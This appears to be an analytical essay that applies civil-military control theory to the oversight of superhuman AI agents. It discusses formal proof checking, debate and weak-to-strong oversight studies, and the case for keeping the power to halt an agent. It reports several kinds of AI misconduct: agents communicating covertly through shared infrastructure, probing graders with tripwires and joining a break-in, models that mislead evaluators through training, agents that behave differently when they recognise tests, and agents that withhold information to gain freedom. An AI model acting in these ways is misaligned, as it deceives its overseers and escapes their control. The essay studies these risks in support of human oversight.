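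Huntington defined professional officers partly by their readiness to obey any legitimate civilian government, so his claim that professionals obey is nearly true by definition. Real officers vary in how ready they are to obey. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 23% of retired senior officers thought an officer should resist carrying out an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial.

Peter Feaver assumed less goodwill in *Armed Servants* (2003), which asks whether generals "work" or "shirk". *Agency Theory*, an article on how well his ideas apply to African countries, explains that a general shirks even if he works hard at a policy his government doesn't want, or if he exaggerates what a mission would require in order to avoid it. The government is like a car owner whose mechanic recommends an expensive repair. To control its generals, it can delegate less, select officers carefully,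 hold audits and hearings, or rely on journalists and rival services to raise the alarm. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that the more resources monitoring takes, the less intrusive it tends to be. Generals decide whether to shirk by estimating how likely civilians are to notice and to punish them.

Feaver also insists that in a democracy civilians have "the right to be wrong". He prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking". A superhuman agent would often have the better argument when it disagreed with its principal, so its developer has to decide in advance whether the agent should be allowed to disobey in those cases.

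Punishment works only if the army accepts it and the civilian leader dares to use it. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two clear cases of insubordination. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, while Bill Clinton kept Colin Powell, who had blocked Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) argues that civilians should do more than set goals and then stand back. He found that Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion constantly questioned their generals. *It is Always Right to Probe* (Garrity, 2002) reports that Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but nobody doubts that the civilians have the final word.

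Churchill's questions show how an amateur can test an expert. In January 1941 he received a report on an exercise in which a simulated German invasion of Britain had been very successful. He asked how many ships and aircraft the Germans were assumed to have, what losses they had taken and where they had got their fuel. As Cohen explained to PBS NewsHour, the answers mattered because the war cabinet was about to decide whether it could spare tanks for North Africa. Churchill could not have planned the invasion himself, but he knew it would need fuel and could check whether anyone had accounted for it.

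Cohen thinks the United States failed in Vietnam because Washington asked its commanders too few of the right questions. It controlled the bombing of the North closely but gave General William Westmoreland a free hand in the South for four years, and never tested his strategy of attrition against what was happening in the field.

Cohen chose four famous leaders who won their wars, so his cases don't show how often such questioning fails. Reason's *Command Performances* suggests that leaders this gifted may be too rare to serve as models for ordinary ones. Cohen replies that Lincoln's main gift was common sense and that an average politician can ask what the army is trying to do and how.

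The 2007 American "surge" in Iraq fits neither Huntington nor Cohen neatly. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, found that George W. Bush ordered it against the advice of his key commanders. Deferring to them would have meant no surge, but Feaver thinks that simply overruling them might have caused a revolt of the generals and destroyed political support for the policy at home. Payne (2023) describes how civilian leaders during that war tried to avoid the political penalty for seeming to go against the military. An AI agent with a long record of success could acquire prestige like the military's, and a minister who overruled it and failed would struggle to defend the decision.

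### Results, rivals and dismissal

Civilians can control experts they don't fully understand because they can see the results, hear from rival experts and replace a general who fails, but all three checks are weaker when the expert is a superhuman agent. Huntington relies most on visible results, Cohen on rival experts and Feaver on dismissal.

Lincoln needed no military training to see that an enemy army had escaped. But results depend on luck as well as skill, and they come late. A principal needs about 200 recorded decisions to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who tosses a coin, and no president makes 200 comparable decisions about war. A layman also cannot see some results. If an agent guarding a company's network reports a year without break-ins, it may have stopped every attempt, missed break-ins or concealed them.

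Churchill had rival experts because his officers had different jobs. When the Royal Air Force considered dropping strips of metal to confuse German radar, its bomber commanders wanted to start at once to reduce their losses. The commanders who defended Britain objected that the Germans would copy the trick. Each side had a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case, and Churchill decided between them. Copies of one AI model don't have differing interests like these.

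Using several agents doesn't guarantee that they stay rivals, even if their developer means to keep them apart. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents found shared infrastructure during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, used it to communicate, and called their joint effort "the collective". Some set hidden tripwires to observe what they took to be the grader and passed on the results, although this could end their own runs. Others refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". A principal who could hear such dissenters would have something like Churchill's quarrelling officers.

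Truman could dismiss MacArthur because the army had other generals who could do the job, and because MacArthur accepted the order. A company can switch off an agent more easily than a president can dismiss a popular general, as long as the agent doesn't resist, but the agent may be harder to replace. If it has rebuilt the company's systems in a way that no employee understands, switching it off may stop the business too. The company can preserve its ability to switch the agent off by always having people or a second, unrelated model run part of the work, but it then pays for a less capable worker as a backup.

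### A proof that a computer can check

A weaker principal can control a stronger agent if checking the work is much easier than doing it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The result of that check doesn't depend on who found the numbers or why.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. Lean is a language for writing these proofs.

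On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof has 17 million lines, and a person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than 23 years of full-time work to finish it.

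The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, since experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors, and two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers accepted every step, working on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. The communities therefore did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or their own ability to follow the argument.

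One of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Using several checkers was a sensible precaution. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof.

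People still have to state the goal correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard describes looking at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with such code. For around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code was only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

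A mathematical goal can be very short. When Anthropic had Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, the agents worked for eleven days, and people contributed no mathematics beyond one line stating the theorem. That line was a complete commander's intent because it left nothing to interpret and a computer could check whether the agents had proved the theorem.

### Strategy and long projects

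Suppose the owner of the online shop asks a superhuman agent how to grow, and it recommends spending $2 million over five years on the shop's own warehouses. She can check the plan's arithmetic but not its value, which depends on what competitors, customers and landlords do after she adopts it. A proof file, by contrast, contains everything needed to check the proof. Even if the shop is doing well in five years, she won't know whether another plan would have done better, because she can't rerun those five years. War plans and government policies have the same problem. People also disagree about what would count as success, and a checker can't settle that disagreement.

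One partial check she can use is the agent's record as a forecaster. The agent could predict next quarter's rents, delivery times and sales, with a probability for each, and she could see how often it was right. If about 80 of every 100 events it called 80% likely happen, she has some reason to trust its probabilities. But skill over three months doesn't prove skill over five years, and she can't test forecasts about plans she rejects. An agent that also runs the shop can make its forecasts come true, for instance by holding back orders until the quarter it predicted would be strong.

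She can also rent one warehouse for six months before buying any. Such a trial works well for anything she can do on a small scale and then undo. But it wouldn't show her how competitors will respond if they wait until the shop is a serious threat. Many military and political decisions, such as declaring war, can't be tried on a small scale.

Finally, she can ask other AI models to criticize the plan, since they can read everything the agent read and find errors she would miss. But if they disagree, she has to decide which of them is right, a smaller version of the original problem.

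### Weak judges of strong models

Researchers have studied that difficulty by having weaker models, or people with less information, judge stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judges had not read the story, but they could see quotations from it that a program had verified. With the debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI models rose from 48% to 76%.

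This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee more capable agents as Churchill oversaw his generals. But the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, and verified quotations remove part of that advantage. Quotations don't reduce the advantage an agent has when the judge can't follow its reasoning.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger opponent as the gap in ability grows. Models played four games in which the overseer tried to catch or outargue the opponent. In chess, the better player would score about 91% with a lead of 400 rating points. At the same gap, the overseer succeeded in 52% of debates, 13.5% of rounds of the party game Mafia, 10% of searches for a hidden flaw in code and 9.4% of war games.

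A principal could try to avoid large capability gaps by using a chain of overseers, in which each model checks one that is only slightly stronger. Smaller gaps make each check more reliable, but the chain fails if any check fails. If five checks each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works 77% of the time.

A weak supervisor might also train a strong model instead of judging each answer. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tests, their best method closed nearly 80% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, simple training on the weak model's answers closed only about 10% of the gap. Predicting what people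 want resembles understanding a commander's intent more than most language tests do.

Those models are long obsolete, and the percentages don't apply to the models of late 2026. But results probably still depend on the size of the gap, because a larger gap leaves the judge with less evidence.

People also defer to AI when they are able to judge its work. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff* a war game at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, in which a team asked a system based on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers noticed this half an hour into the game, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Captain Theo Lipsky, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes giving officers deliberately faulty models in exercises and grading them on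 whether they notice. This could teach officers to use the judgment they have, though it can't help with mistakes they aren't able to recognize.

### The delegation model without its assumptions

In the economic model, limits work because the commander knows the general's bias, can describe every possible action as a distance on a map, and can see how far the general has gone. A commander of a superhuman agent may have none of these advantages.

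The commander does not know the agent's true bias, so she may set the wrong limit. Suppose she estimates from tests that the bias is 0.1, sets the limit at 0.9 and expects a loss of 0.009. If the true bias is 0.5, the loss under that limit is 0.142, about 16 times what she expected and well above the 0.083 she would have lost by deciding alone. An agent that recognises tests can cause this error by acting less biased during them.

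**Nobody can list every action to forbid.** A halt line on a map covers every way of advancing too far, but an engineer who forbids an agent to delete backups hasn't covered every way of losing them. An agent whose account can't delete files may still be able to shorten the time the storage service keeps them, after which the service deletes them itself. A list of permitted actions would close that gap, but it would also exclude the methods that only the agent would think of, which are a large part of the reason for using a superhuman agent.

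**A capable agent can gain freedom by keeping its principal ignorant.** Under the model, a commander should give her general more freedom when she is more uncertain. This helps her when the enemy causes the uncertainty, but harms her when the general causes it. Suppose a general has a bias of 0.3, and his commander must either decide alone or give him full freedom. If he reports honestly and narrows the possible distances to a range of 0.5, she should decide alone, with an expected loss of 0.021. If he withholds the report and makes the range seem to be 2, her expected loss from deciding alone rises to 0.333. She therefore gives him full freedom and loses 0.090, more than four times as much as with the honest report.

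An agent can mislead its principal without planning to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to earn the approval of human evaluators who had only a few minutes for each answer. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Evaluators accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than from the original ones, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. UK AISI found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a principal can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch such answers.

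### Leaving everything to intent

Some people conclude that humans should state their intent well and then not intervene. Once an agent is better than its supervisor, the supervisor's corrections tend to lower its accuracy, as they did in the experiments on human overrides. Corrections to a complex plan may do more harm, because changing one step can ruin others that depend on it. In war, a supervisor's hesitation also gives the enemy time.

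Lacey takes this reasoning furthest. In his account, people still decide whether to start a war, but the AI then works from a commander's intent that is probably tens of thousands of pages long. Teams of people and AI systems write it in advance and test it in thousands of simulations. He expects the AI to pursue the intent without moral considerations of its own, so the document has to contain every restraint that commanders now leave to an officer's conscience.

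The best reply is that this argument justifies much less than Lacey wants, because it shows only that a layman should not correct an expert's moves, not that she should be unable to stop him. Lincoln controlled his generals by choosing, questioning and dismissing them, and he didn't need better tactical judgment than theirs to do it. The experiments on overrides measured mistakes by systems with no aims of their own, so they can't show how valuable it is to be able to stop a disloyal agent.

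Suppose that mistaken halts would waste 2% of a campaign's value, and that the power to halt would prevent half of all betrayals. If a betrayal would destroy the campaign's whole value, the power is worth keeping whenever the chance of betrayal is above 4%. If it would do ten times as much damage, because the agent also controls other forces, the threshold falls to 0.4%. Lacey avoids this calculation by assuming that the systems remain aligned. An opponent who strikes within seconds could still make the power to halt useless in the first battle, but few campaigns end with that battle, and Lacey himself expects ground troops to be necessary afterwards.

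The length of the document is also a problem. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read 30,000 pages. She would have to rely on AI systems to tell her whether the document expressed what she wanted, and AI systems would have helped to write it. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem could serve as the only means of control because it fitted on one line and people knew exactly what it meant.

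### Waiting for control to catch up

Others conclude that developers should hold capability back until people can supervise it. If supervision becomes less reliable as the gap between agents and their supervisors grows, each more capable model will be harder to supervise, and METR's reviewers already attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limits. Csernatoni adds that institutions learn slowly. Unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until a security alert in July prompted a wider investigation.

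In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI took about that long to understand a single warning sign it already had. The delay would help if researchers knew what to look for, but it is short for discovering a kind of misbehaviour that nobody expected. Csernatoni fears that the industry's calls for a slower pace will become "performative restraint", because the companies keep much of the power to define the risks and decide what outsiders may examine.

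The most serious objection to holding back is that if one laboratory or country waits and another doesn't, the most capable agents end up with the principals who care least about control. Holding back also means giving up useful capability, as rulers who weakened their armies found when they had to fight. And some problems of supervision may appear only in stronger models, so researchers can't learn to solve them without building those models.

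This objection is strong against a pause by one company but much weaker against an agreement that rivals can verify. The point about learning supports building stronger models for study under tight restrictions, but not putting them in charge of anything. A principal can also limit an agent's authority instead of its capability. A superhuman agent that may only submit formal proofs can be as capable as its developer likes, provided that the computer it runs on is secure, because a proof checker will reject a wrong proof. Letting the same agent direct a war or run a company for five years would require a kind of supervision that nobody has shown to work.
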